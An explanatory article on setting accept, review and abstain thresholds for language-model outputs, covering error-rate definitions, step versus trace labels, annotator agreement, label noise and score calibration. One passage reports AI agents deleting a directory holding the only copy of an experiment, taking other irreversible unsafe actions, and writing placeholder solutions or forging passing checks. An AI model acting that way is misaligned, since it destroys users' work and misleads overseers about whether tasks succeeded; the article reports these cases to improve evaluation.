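# Setting accept, review and abstain thresholds for AI model outputs from labelled data

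## The decision, the two thresholds and the error rates

Selective prediction means using a machine-learning model's output only when some measure of confidence in it is high enough, and withholding it otherwise. The model answers fewer questions, but a smaller share of the answers people use are wrong. Engineers first developed the idea for character-recognition machines, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

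A *trace* is a model's full written output on one problem, including both its reasoning and its final answer. A *step* is any part of the trace that someone could judge separately, such as a line of reasoning or an agent's action. A *verifier* is any signal that scores a trace or a step for correctness. It may be a separate model trained to find errors, a language model used as a judge, or a small classifier (a probe) that reads the first model's internal activations. Simpler verifiers use the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, or measure how often several attempts at the same problem agree.

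For each trace, the model's operator can *accept* the output (use it unchecked), *review* it (send it to a more expensive check, often by a human expert) or *abstain* (withhold it). The usual rule sets two thresholds on the verifier's score. The operator accepts outputs that score above the upper threshold, abstains on those below the lower one, and reviews those in between.

Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* that two thresholds are enough, provided the score is a calibrated probability (among traces with a score of 0.8, 80% are correct). Suppose the operator assigns a penalty to each review, each wrong trace accepted and each correct trace withheld. As the score rises, the expected penalty for accepting falls steadily, the expected penalty for withholding grows steadily, and the penalty for a review stays the same. Accepting is therefore best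 at the top of the scale and withholding at the bottom. Review is best in the middle, unless its penalty is so large that the two thresholds meet and the review band disappears. The three penalties determine where the thresholds sit.

Kiyani and colleagues use "reject" to mean discarding a response without review. But in the older literature on classifiers, it means only that the classifier gives no answer, and a person may well handle the case next.

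### One thousand labelled traces

To set thresholds, an operator needs traces whose correctness is known. A *trace-level label* is a judgement on the whole trace, usually on whether its final answer is correct, while *step-level labels* judge each step. Take an invented set of 1,000 traces with trace-level labels, in four bands from the highest verifier scores to the lowest:

| Score band | Traces | Share correct | Correct | Wrong |
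|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (highest) | 400 | 98% | 392 | 8 |
| B | 300 | 90% | 270 | 30 |
| C | 200 | 70% | 140 | 60 |
| D (lowest) | 100 | 30% | 30 | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 83.2% | 832 | 168 |

The *base error rate*, the share of all traces that are wrong before the operator withholds any, is 16.8%. If the upper threshold is between bands B and C, the operator accepts 700 traces, and 38 of them are wrong.

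| Rate | Meaning | Calculation | Value | Other name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of traces accepted without review | 700/1,000 | 70% | |
| Selective error | Share of accepted traces that are wrong | 38/700 | 5.4% | Selective risk |
| Accepted-and-wrong rate | Share of all traces that are both accepted and wrong | 38/1,000 | 3.8% | Generalized risk |
| False-accept rate | Share of wrong traces that are accepted | 38/168 | 22.6% | Type-I error |

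The same 38 traces produce all three error figures, so a contract that promises "5% error" is ambiguous unless it specifies the denominator. Suppose the operator wants to accept as many traces as the contract allows. If the 5% is a selective error, the operator can accept all of band A and 240 traces picked at random from band B, which makes 640 traces with 32 wrong, or 64% coverage. If it is an accepted-and-wrong rate, 50 wrong traces are allowed, so the operator can accept bands A and B and another 40 traces from band C, which makes 740 traces, or 74% coverage. If it is a false-accept rate, only 8 of the 168 wrong traces may be accepted. Band A already contains 8, so the operator can accept only that band, and coverage is 40%.

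(Picking at random within a band is not a trick for the sake of the example. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, show that the best rule for a fixed error target may have to randomise when many cases share the same risk at the threshold. With finely graded scores the need usually vanishes.)

Converting between the rates takes one line:

accepted-and-wrong rate = coverage × selective error = base error rate × false-accept rate

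Selective error equals the base error rate times the false-accept rate, divided by coverage. In the example, that is 16.8% × 22.6% ÷ 70%, or about 5.4%. Selective error can therefore be high even when the false-accept rate is low, if the model is usually wrong. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tested two small open models on OlympiadBench, a set of hard mathematics problems. Phi-3 answered 16% correctly and Qwen2.5 answered 43%. If a verifier had a false-accept rate of 5% on both models and, generously, accepted every correct answer, Phi-3 would have 42 wrong answers among 202 accepted per 1,000 problems, a selective error of 21%. Qwen2.5 would have a selective error of about 6%.

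*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) recommends selective risk for telling a patient how likely an accepted prediction is to be wrong, and generalized risk for judging the system over every case it processes. Kiyani and colleagues control the false-accept rate instead. A 5% target for that rate is a different requirement from a 5% target for selective error, so the two can't be compared without the conversion.

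Even selective error is an average. The 5.4% in the example combines band A, where 2% of the traces are wrong, with band B, where 10% are. A user who receives an answer from band B faces almost twice the reported risk of error.

The lower threshold introduces another error, which is withholding correct traces. If it sits between bands C and D, 200 traces go to review and the operator withholds 100, of which 30 were correct. Kiyani and colleagues count such losses as a share of all correct traces (their type-II error), which here is 30/832, or 3.6%. If the reviewer makes no mistakes, review releases the 140 correct traces in band C and stops the 60 wrong ones. Users then receive 840 answers, of which 38 are wrong, an error rate of 4.5% among delivered answers. Someone could honestly report this figure, too, as "the error rate". It would be higher if the reviewer missed some wrong traces.

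### How well the scores rank

All of these figures are for one pair of thresholds. To compare verifiers before choosing any threshold, researchers commonly use the area under the ROC curve, or AUC. The curve plots the share of correct traces accepted against the false-accept rate, with one point for each possible threshold. In the example, at the threshold between bands B and C, 662 of the 832 correct traces (79.6%) are accepted and the false-accept rate is 22.6%.

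The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. The example contains 832 × 168 = 139,776 pairs of a correct and a wrong trace. The correct trace is in a higher band in 107,620 of them and in the same band in 21,736, so the AUC is (107,620 + 10,868)/139,776, or about 0.85.

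AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every score between 0 and 1 would leave it unchanged, but the scores could no longer be read as probabilities. AUC also does not depend on how often the model is wrong, which is one of Traub and colleagues' objections to it. As the Phi-3 and Qwen2.5 calculation above shows, two deployments can have the same AUC and very different selective errors.

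One alternative is to average the selective error over all levels of coverage. Traub and colleagues argue that this gives far too much weight to mistakes at the top of the ranking. If the highest-scoring trace is wrong and the next is correct, the selective error is 100% when the operator accepts one trace and 50% when the operator accepts two. Traub and colleagues propose instead averaging the accepted-and-wrong rate, whose denominator is always the total number of traces. In a benchmark of 13 confidence-scoring methods on six data sets, this change altered the ranking of the methods on five of the data sets.

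Raising the upper threshold can never increase the accepted-and-wrong rate or the false-accept rate, because it only removes traces from the accepted set. Selective error can increase if the removed traces are mostly correct, because its denominator shrinks too. *Certified by Abstention* (2026), a study of statistical guarantees for verifiers, gives this possible increase as the reason one standard method for bounding error rates does not apply directly to selective error.

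### From labelled traces to future ones

The operator uses the thousand labelled traces to set thresholds for future traces. These labelled traces, called the *calibration set*, must be separate from those used to train the verifier, since a verifier may look better on traces it has already learned from. *Certified by Abstention* fits the verifier signal on a training split and then freezes it. It then sorts the calibration traces from highest score to lowest and counts the wrong ones among the top *k*. In the example, 38 of the top 700 traces are wrong.

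The other precaution concerns where the traces come from. Calibration traces and future traces are *exchangeable* if swapping them would not change their joint distribution. Every way of dividing the same traces between the two sets is then equally likely, so the labelled traces are a fair guide to the unlabelled ones. Future traces may include hard problems, as long as those problems were equally likely to land in either set. Independent draws from one unchanging source are always exchangeable, and *Certified by Abstention* assumes such draws.

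Ordinary events can break exchangeability, such as when the developer updates the model or users switch from asking about algebra to asking about geometry. It also fails if labels come only from traces that drew a complaint, because those are not a random sample. Even when exchangeability holds, 38 wrong traces out of 700 is only an estimate of the error rate, and another sample would change it. A guarantee about future error therefore needs a statistical bound as well as a count.

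### Origins of the reject option

Chow (1957) treated character recognition as statistical inference and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. His *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the optimum rejection rule and the general relation between the error and reject rates. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, restated the rule for two classes as declining to decide whenever the more probable class has a probability below some *t*, which depends on the relative costs of error and rejection. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, focused instead on the trade-off between coverage and the error rate on accepted cases, and studied what is achievable when a perfect classifier exists. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification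 for Deep Neural Networks*, applied that formulation to deep networks. Because meaningful costs are often hard to state, such as the cost of an autopilot handing control back to the driver, they had the user set a target error rate instead. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, their method guaranteed with 99.9% probability an error of at most 2% while answering almost 60% of cases. An answer counted as correct if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.

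Hellman and Raviv's version is already close to the modern one. If the two classes are "correct trace" and "wrong trace", the rule accepts when the probability of correctness is at least *t*, withholds when it is at most 1 − *t*, and makes no decision in between. Kiyani and colleagues weight the two kinds of mistake separately, so their middle band need not be symmetrical.

An operator can state the goal as a set of costs, a maximum selective error or a minimum coverage. Franc and colleagues prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, which ranks cases by their risk of error and accepts those below a cutoff. The choice between them depends mostly on which of these the operator can specify.

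### What changes with language models

A person can often check a photograph's single label at a glance, but a trace may run to pages. Kiyani and colleagues describe the strong check as inspecting an output line by line, or testing it in the outside world, using context that may not be in the text. Mathematics problems with known answers are an exception, because a program can compare the final answers. This is a large part of why so much of the research uses them, but the results don't automatically carry over to a legal memo that only a lawyer can judge.

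Traces can also be partly right. A trace with nine sound steps and one bad one is usually labelled "wrong" if its final answer is wrong. Davidov and colleagues note that a model may also reach a correct intermediate answer and then revise it into an incorrect one, or recover from an early mistake. A score for the work so far is therefore different from the probability that the final answer will be correct. The two-threshold rule can use either. In the framework of Kiyani and colleagues, a decision may apply to a full output or a single step, and rejecting a step can trigger another attempt at it.

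When a model writes a long trace, the operator must also decide when to abstain, a choice that hardly arose with classifiers. Earlier studies cited by Davidov and colleagues found that wrong traces tend to be longer than correct ones, so an operator who waits for the complete trace before abstaining has already wasted much of the computation. Stopping midway saves some of it. Deciding before the model writes anything saves the most, but it is often hard to tell from the problem alone where a particular attempt will go wrong.

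A model's own decision about whether to attempt a problem can also be unreliable. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to choose between solving a problem and delegating it to a stronger system. One version of Qwen3-4B learned from a stronger model's explanations. It chose to solve 82.4% of the mathematics problems itself, close to the 81.8% that it could solve in at least one of five attempts. But only 79.0% of its individual choices were right, fewer than if it had attempted every problem. Reinforcement learning with a reward for each right choice raised the figure to 87.8%.

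## Collecting labels on whole traces and on single steps

The running example takes its 1,000 labels as given. In practice a program, a person or another model has to supply them, and each makes its own kind of mistake.

The cheapest way to label a whole trace is to match its answer against a key, but this needs rules for what counts as a match. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, labelled physics solutions written by language models. They accepted algebraically equivalent answers but not numbers that agree only after generous rounding, so 0.18 does not automatically match 0.175. For software, a program runs the code against a set of tests. If there is no key or test, an expert or a judge model has to read the trace.

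Answer keys can be wrong too. Yeadon and colleagues closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found that 16 of the reference answers were incorrect or made no physical sense. When a reference answer is wrong, matching against it marks correct outputs as wrong and can accept an output that gives the same wrong answer.

Step-level labels cost far more because someone has to follow the working. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Lightman and colleagues (2023) had human experts label steps on 75,000 questions. Automated labelling replaces this human work with computation. The paper estimates that the step labels for one well-known process reward model, a verifier that scores each step, took more than 17 billion generated tokens (word fragments), and those for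 another took more than 4 billion. Human annotators' pay depends on the task. Annotators for *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of mathematics tutoring, received 20 US cents per item, a rate at which 1,000 labels would cost $200, but a physicist checking derivations would presumably charge more.

| Source of label | What it records | Cost | Common mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Whether the final answer fits the key | Almost none | Faulty key, lucky answer |
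| Code execution | Whether the tests pass | Low | Faults or damage outside the tests |
| Expert | Final answer, steps or both | Highest | Missed errors, disagreement on the exact step |
| Judge model | Final answer, steps or both | Moderate | Too many or too few flags |
| Repeated continuation | How often a partial trace leads to a correct answer | High | Chance, dependence on the continuing model |

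### Two meanings of a step label

A step label can record either whether the step is correct or whether the trace will still reach a correct answer from there. If the third step of a trace contains an arithmetic slip of a kind the model usually corrects a few lines later, the first label should be negative and the second positive. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* that researchers use "process reward model" for verifiers that assess either one.

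Repeated continuation produces the second kind. A program cuts the trace after a step, has a model finish it *N* times from there, and counts the *K* attempts that end in the right answer. The ratio *K*/*N* estimates the chance of success from that point. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) stresses that the estimate is noisy, because *N* is small and a second run could give a different *K*. With eight continuations and a true chance of 50%, the standard deviation of the ratio is about 18 percentage points.

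Many pipelines then reduce the count to a yes or no. The standard rule, according to *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026), marks a step positive if at least one continuation succeeds. This is very lenient. If only one in ten continuations from a step succeeds on average, sampling eight will still get the step marked positive 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸).

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes two ways such labels fail as a measure of correctness. A wrong step gets a positive label when the model later corrects itself, and a correct step gets a negative label when the model later makes a mistake. With a stronger model continuing the trace, the first error becomes more common and the second less common, so a step's label can depend on which model is used. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*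 (2026) reports that automatic step labels can be worse than those from judge models or people, although keeping only labels on which several methods agree improves them.

The success estimate is still useful to an operator deciding whether a half-finished trace deserves more computing time. A reader who will rely on the third step, however, wants to know whether that step is true. Problems arise when an operator collects one kind of label but sets a threshold as though it were the other.

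Other methods reduce the work needed for both. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) measures how far each step moves a model's probabilities towards the known right answer and away from a wrong one, and reports using over 80% less time and computation than repeated continuation. Gadetsky and colleagues train a step verifier without correctness labels, using the probabilities that a language model assigns to "correct" and "incorrect" markers placed after each step. An operator can use either method to train a verifier, but still needs trustworthy labels to measure how often the verifier is wrong.

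### Why annotators stop at the first error

Correctness labels for the steps of a trace usually stop at the first error, as in 1, 1, 1, 0. A later step may follow logically from a false premise, and it is hard to say whether that makes it correct, so Duan and colleagues leave every step after the first error unlabelled. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) instead labels the trace up to each step. Once that partial trace contains an error, every extension of it does too, so the position of the first error again determines every label.

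The first error in a solution is not always the one that makes the final answer wrong. Yeadon and colleagues gave their annotators an example in which a body falls from height R, but step 2 of the solution gives the height as 2R and later steps use that value consistently. Step 7 contains a separate mistake about relative displacement, which determines the final number. The correct label is still step 2, because it contains the first error. Finding the most damaging step instead would have required annotators to judge cause and effect within the argument, which Yeadon and colleagues expected to be less reliable.

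Teams also differ on what counts as an error. Yeadon and colleagues count any false statement, even one that is irrelevant to the answer or that the model later corrects. They do not count an approach that the model tries and drops, or a plausible claim without a proof. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied AI agents that write software, operate computers and analyse scientific data. They count a step as an error only if the agent commits to a decision, the decision is wrong on the evidence available at that point, and it leads away from any solution. A false aside that changes nothing is an error only under the first definition, so the two studies' rates of "traces containing an error" are not comparable.

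The agent data give a practical reason to concentrate on the first mistake. On software tasks, the step after a correct step was wrong 3.0% of the time, and the step after a wrong step was wrong 40.4% of the time. Labels on later steps would therefore record much of the same trouble again. But in about 43% of the runs that failed, Rahman and colleagues found no single turning point, only a gradual build-up of weak decisions. A first-error label has nothing to point to in such a run. (Their preprint still contains unfilled placeholders, so the figures may change.)

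### How far annotators agree

Yeadon and colleagues ran a pilot in which six annotators independently labelled 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the final answer was correct, and 85.9% of the time on whether the trace contained an error. They agreed on the exact step of the first error only 43.4% of the time, or 64.3% if a difference of one step counts as agreement.

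The main study had a similar pattern. Physicists labelled 174 traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 labelled all of them and GPT-5.5 generated counterarguments to its verdicts. The two sets of labels matched on the final answer for 95.6% of the traces that both covered, and on whether the reasoning contained any error for 79.3%. When both labels identified a step, it was the same step in 51.4% of cases, compared with 15.1% for steps picked at random. The lead author then settled the disagreements without seeing which labels came from the physicists and which from the models.

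Other studies report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance: (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). If two annotators each pass 90% of traces, they would agree 82% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. Rahman and colleagues report a kappa of 0.77 on whether an agent's run contains a mistake and 0.73 on where the first one is. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports much less agreement about agents that browse the web: 0.53 to 0.57 on whether the task succeeded, and 0.36 to 0.45 on whether the agent had worked well.

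Web tasks are hard to label partly because success is vague. Suppose a user asks for a table through Resy and the agent books one through OpenTable. Rosset and colleagues would count this as a success, since the user mainly wanted a table. They also reviewed 30 runs from an existing benchmark that human annotators had marked successful, and rejected 8 under their own guidelines.

Judge models have even more trouble locating mistakes. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best named the exact step in 26.8% of the software runs and 32.3% of the computer-use runs. Deciding only whether a run had failed was easier, but the models erred in opposite directions. On software, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but 39% of the runs it flagged were fine. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failures. Results are better on shorter, simpler material.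 In *MisconceptDialogue*, the judge model's verdict differed from the human consensus on 3 of 100 dialogues. In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026), a human inspector checked 180 responses in which a judge model had reported faulty reasoning and found wrong steps in all of them.

For setting thresholds, labels that record whether a trace is wrong are much more reliable than labels that record where it goes wrong. An operator who needs the location will probably have to pay for a second annotator and for someone to settle disagreements between the two.

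### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Yeadon and colleagues gave every trace two independent labels, one for the final answer and one for the first false step. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had each answered 79 questions, which made 237 traces. Of these, 130 had a correct answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a correct answer with an error in the reasoning. Those 24 are about 10% of all traces and 16% of traces with correct answers.

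Most of the errors did not affect the answer. Eight were in explorations that the model abandoned or in passages that it corrected. Seven concerned side claims, and seven were numerical or algebraic slips too small to change the result. The argument for the answer failed in only two traces. In one of them, the question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model argued that the *amplitude* goes down and answered "down", which was right because the frequency also falls.

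These counts are small and somewhat uncertain. The lead author settled the label for 16 of the 24 traces, and the labellers had access to the reference answers, which may have made it easier to overlook errors in traces that reached a correct answer.

Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) report a larger count in *Unmasking Reasoning Processes*, from a test of 14 models on 150 mathematics problems. Among 996 traces with correct answers, 66 (6.6%) scored 3 or less out of 10 for their reasoning, and Zheng and colleagues call these "lucky guesses". That label is probably too strong for some of the 66, which may be sound solutions that took another route. A judge model marks each step by comparing it with a short human-written outline, and the score then loses up to 3 points for unusual length and up to 5 for an early error. If the judge rejects only the first step of a five-step trace, the score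 starts at 8 and drops to 3. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with human ones.

An agent can complete its task and still cause damage along the way. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The build succeeded, and the benchmark scored the run as solved. An audit of all their runs found 65 unsafe actions, three quarters of them irreversible. Other agents wrote placeholder solutions or forged a passing check. If trace-level labels were based on the tests, all such runs would be labelled correct in the calibration set, and a threshold set from those labels would accept similar runs.

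A trace can also earn a good process label and a bad outcome label. Rosset and colleagues give full marks for process to an agent that finds the right product but then reaches a login page it has no password for, even though the user still has no product. The outcome label is the one to use when deciding whether to tell the user that the job is done.

Giving a judge model the answer key so that it can produce both labels at once may not help it catch faulty traces that reach correct answers. Yeadon and colleagues tested eight judges with and without the key. Average balanced accuracy (the mean of the share of faulty traces flagged and the share of sound traces passed) rose from 0.637 without the key to 0.796 with it. Nearly all of the gain in catching errors came from traces with wrong answers, and the judges showed no sign of improvement on the 24 faulty traces with correct answers.

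In a follow-up, seven of the judges were shown traces with wrong answers and told that each trace's own wrong answer was the certified one. The share of traces flagged fell by 66 percentage points, to well below the share flagged with no key. Showing a false key beside a sound trace raised the share flagged by 58 points, and most of the new flags were on a step in the middle of the argument. Step labels from a judge that has seen the key therefore partly repeat the trace-level label, including any mistakes in the key.

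### What label noise does to a threshold

In the running example, the operator who accepts bands A and B accepts 700 traces, of which 662 have the label "correct" and 38 the label "wrong". Suppose that 3% of the 662 are really wrong. That adds about 20 wrong traces, so the true selective error is 58/700, or 8.3%, when the labels show 5.4%. In general, if *e* is the selective error according to the labels and *n* is the share of accepted "correct" labels that are false,

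true selective error = *e* + *n*(1 − *e*)

False "wrong" labels do little to offset false "correct" labels. If 3% of the "wrong" labels are also false, only about one of the 38 traces labelled "wrong" is correct. The imbalance grows as the verifier improves, because nearly all the traces it accepts are labelled "correct".

The 3% noise reduces coverage by much more than 3 points. The operator in the example accepted 640 traces to meet a 5% selective error target. With the noise included, about 50 of them (7.9%) are wrong. To bring the true error down to 5%, the operator could accept only band A and about three more traces, and coverage would fall from 64% to 40%. If the noise is the same in every band, the operator could not meet a target below 3% at any coverage.

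Collecting more labels of the same quality only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise, and a proven bound computed from those labels also bounds the wrong quantity.

An audit does help if a more careful checker relabels a random sample of the accepted traces marked "correct". *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) describes one for a judge model. Annotators mark the first substantive error in each response they reject and ignore faults of style or notation. The paper's "false-acceptance rate" is the share of judge-accepted responses that humans reject. This is *n* in the formula above, not the false-accept rate of the running example. If 6 of 200 audited traces are wrong, the estimate of *n* is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1% to 6.4%. The true selective error in the example would then be between 6.5% and 11.5%.

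Some apparent label noise comes from an unsettled definition of "correct". Applying the rates from the physics study to the 662 accepted traces with correct answers illustrates this. With the same verifier and threshold, selective error is 5.4% if "correct" refers only to the final answer, about 6.7% if the argument must also support the answer (2 failures per 154 correct answers), and about 20% if the trace must contain no false statements (24 failures per 154).

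### Building the labelled set

The definition therefore has to be settled before anyone labels the traces that will set the threshold. A small pilot shows which distinctions annotators can make. Yeadon and colleagues began with four fields and dropped two, because annotators gave the same coherence rating in 92% of cases and mostly used two of the error types. False starts caused the most disagreement in the pilot, which led to the rule about exploration. The protocol should also cover how to handle invalid questions. The textbook-proof study removes an invalid question for every model and recomputes all the affected scores, so that no model benefits from a selective deletion.

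Annotators should not see the verifier's score. Rosset and colleagues first had people judge web tasks unaided, then showed them an automatic verifier's verdict and reasons. They changed 16.6% of their outcome judgements, nearly always from success to failure. The verifier may have spotted things they had missed, but labels made this way partly copy the verifier, so a threshold tested on them will look better than it is. The final answer can also influence annotators. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore plans to have them read the reasoning with the answer masked, but the study has no results yet.

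The calibration traces should come from the deployed system's real traffic, in its real proportions. Research benchmarks often aren't sampled this way. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test of logical and scientific reasoning, balances sound and flawed solutions and excludes those with a wrong answer but no fault that annotators could find in the reasoning. These choices make it a cleaner test of verifiers but a poor calibration set. If the operator in the example kept all 168 wrong traces and only 168 of the correct ones, the top two bands would hold 38 wrong and about 134 correct traces. Selective error would be 22% instead of 5.4%, while the false-accept rate would stay at 22.6%.

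Oversampling is sometimes worthwhile when the failures of interest are rare. In the planned study, the expected rate of silent failures (correct answers with invalid reasoning) is about 10% of responses. If too few turn up, the study will add extra suspicious cases under a rule set in advance and give each added case a lower weight, so that the totals still describe the original population. An operator can do the same if someone records how likely each trace was to be sampled.

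The operator should also split the data by problem, not by trace. Attempts at the same problem share its wording, answer and difficulty. If some are used to train the verifier and others to calibrate it, the verifier may recognise the problem, and its scores will look better than they would on new problems. Repeated attempts also carry less information than the same number of independent traces. Yeadon and colleagues resample whole questions when they compute confidence intervals, because treating the three traces per question as independent would make the intervals too narrow. A standard correction divides the number of traces by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of attempts per problem and *r* is the correlation between their labels. With ten attempts at each of 100 problems and a correlation of 0.5, the thousand traces carry about as much information as 180 independent ones.

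The operator needs one set of problems to train the verifier, another to set the thresholds and a third to test the result. Training labels can be cheap, noisy and unrepresentative. Duan and colleagues, for instance, pay only for labels on traces their verifier is unsure about, and match the performance of full labelling at half the cost. Selecting traces this way would bias a calibration set, which needs the easy traces in their natural proportion. Calibration and test labels have to record exactly what the operator is promising, and the operator should open the test labels only after the thresholds are final. If the operator changes a threshold because of the test result, the test set has become part of the calibration set and the operator needs a new test set.

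### Which deployments need step labels

Trace-level labels are enough when the user uses only the final answer, there is a reliable way to check it, and the system makes one decision at the end. Numerical problems meet these conditions, as does code that runs in isolation if the tests cover what the user cares about. Trace-level labels are also enough for predicting, partway through, whether a trace will end well, since each partial trace can be given the label of the full trace it came from.

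Step-level labels are needed when people will rely on the reasoning itself, as with a proof, a legal memo or a worked solution for a student. They are also needed when an agent can do harm while reaching a good result, or when the operator wants to keep the sound part of a trace and discard the rest. Jia and colleagues show that a verifier can learn to score steps from final-answer labels alone, on the principle that a trace is correct only if every step is. That principle does not hold for the 24 physics traces. An operator who trains such a verifier still needs people to read the working and label some steps in order to set a threshold on its step scores.

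## Turning verifier scores into probabilities of being correct

A verifier's score may not match the probability that an answer is correct, even when the score lies between 0 and 1. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) tested a reward model trained on millions of comparisons showing which of two answers is better. When they converted its scores to the range from 0 to 1, the model predicted a 90% chance of correctness for a group of answers, but only 47% of them were correct.

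An operator can use labelled traces to measure how often traces with a given score are correct, and adjust the score to match. Suppose the verifier in the running example gave raw scores of 0.99 to band A, 0.97 to band B, 0.90 to band C and 0.60 to band D. If these were calibrated probabilities, 90% of the traces in band C would be correct, but only 70% are.

### Measuring calibration

A *reliability diagram* shows such gaps. The operator groups traces with similar scores into bins, then plots the share correct in each bin against its average score. A calibrated verifier's points lie on the diagonal. All four points in the example lie below it, so the verifier is overconfident in every band, slightly in band A (average score 0.99, share correct 0.98) and badly in band D (average score 0.60, share correct 0.30).

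The *expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of traces in each bin:

ECE = Σ (traces in bin ÷ all traces) × |average score in bin − share correct in bin|

With one bin per band, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.07 + 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.095. The average score over all the traces (0.927) also exceeds the share correct (0.832) by 0.095. The two figures are equal because the scores are too high in every band. If a verifier scores some bins too high and others too low, the ECE is larger than the difference between the average score and the share correct.

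The choice of bins affects the ECE. Suppose a verifier gives 0.93 to 400 traces that are 98% correct, and 0.97 to 300 traces that are 90% correct. In separate bins, the gaps between score and accuracy would add 0.041 to the ECE of a set of 1,000 traces. In a single bin for all scores above 0.9, they nearly cancel and add only 0.001. Since many verifiers give most of their scores above 0.9, the usual ten bins of equal width can hide much of the miscalibration.

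Small samples inflate the measured ECE. Even if the example's scores were perfectly calibrated, an operator would by chance measure an ECE of about 0.05 on average with 100 traces, and about 0.015 with 1,000.

Two other measures need no bins. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score and the label, where the label is 1 for a correct trace and 0 for a wrong one. *Log loss* is the average of −ln(score) over correct traces and −ln(1 − score) over wrong ones. Lower is better for both, but log loss penalizes confident mistakes much more. A wrong trace with a score of 0.99 has a squared difference of 0.98 and a log loss of 4.6. At a score of 0.9999, the squared difference barely rises, while the log loss doubles to 9.2.

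### Zero calibration error from a useless score

A verifier that ignores the trace and always returns 0.832, the share of correct traces in the example, has an ECE of exactly zero, because 83.2% of the traces it scores 0.832 are correct. But since every trace gets the same score, a cutoff of 0.8 accepts all of them and a cutoff of 0.9 accepts none. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) warns that binned measures can reward a predictor for returning the average every time.

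The constant score lacks *sharpness*. A calibrated score is sharp if it is often close to 0 or 1, so that it settles what to do with a trace. The Brier score captures both calibration and sharpness. If a trace's true chance of being correct is *q* and the verifier reports *p*, the average penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first term on the right measures miscalibration and is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The second is small when *q* is near 0 or 1, so it is lower for a verifier that separates sound traces from bad ones. For the raw scores in the example, the two terms average 0.0185 and 0.0978, which sum to a Brier score of 0.116.

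| Score | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.832 | 0 | 0.140 | 0.453 |
| Raw | 0.095 | 0.116 | 0.387 |
| Share correct in the trace's band | 0 | 0.098 | 0.320 |

By ECE, the constant beats the raw score and ties with the calibrated one. The other two measures put it last.

The same thing happens with real verifiers. Agnihotri and Kapoor used 100 labels to calibrate three of them on answers from other language models: FuturixAI's "decision model", the 27-billion-parameter language model it was built on, and the reward model from the start of this section. Their ECEs were 0.058, 0.059 and 0.073. The first two had nearly the same ECE, but their Brier scores were 0.184 and 0.222, and their AUCs were 0.81 and 0.71. For this reason, Agnihotri and Kapoor report ECE but don't use it to choose between verifiers.

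### Platt scaling, temperature scaling and isotonic regression

A *calibration map* is a function that turns a raw score into a probability. Fitting any of the three common maps requires a set of traces, each with a raw score and a label of correct or wrong.

John Platt proposed the first in 1999 for support vector machines, an older kind of classifier. *Platt scaling* works on log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which are 0 for a score of 0.5, about 2.2 for 0.9 and about 4.6 for 0.99. It multiplies the log-odds of the raw score by a number *a*, adds a number *b*, and converts the result back to a probability:

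calibrated score = σ(*a* × log-odds + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

A program chooses the *a* and *b* that give the lowest log loss on the labelled traces. In the example they are about 1.07 and −1.42. Band C's raw score of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20, the formula turns this into 0.93, and the calibrated score is 0.72. (If the verifier's score has no fixed range, the formula can use the score itself in place of the log-odds.)

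Platt scaling needs few labels because it estimates only two numbers. Agnihotri and Kapoor found that about 100 labels were enough for their model. However, the method can fit only one kind of curve. For instance, it can lower high scores and raise low ones, but it can't correct a verifier that is overconfident at both ends of the scale and underconfident in the middle.

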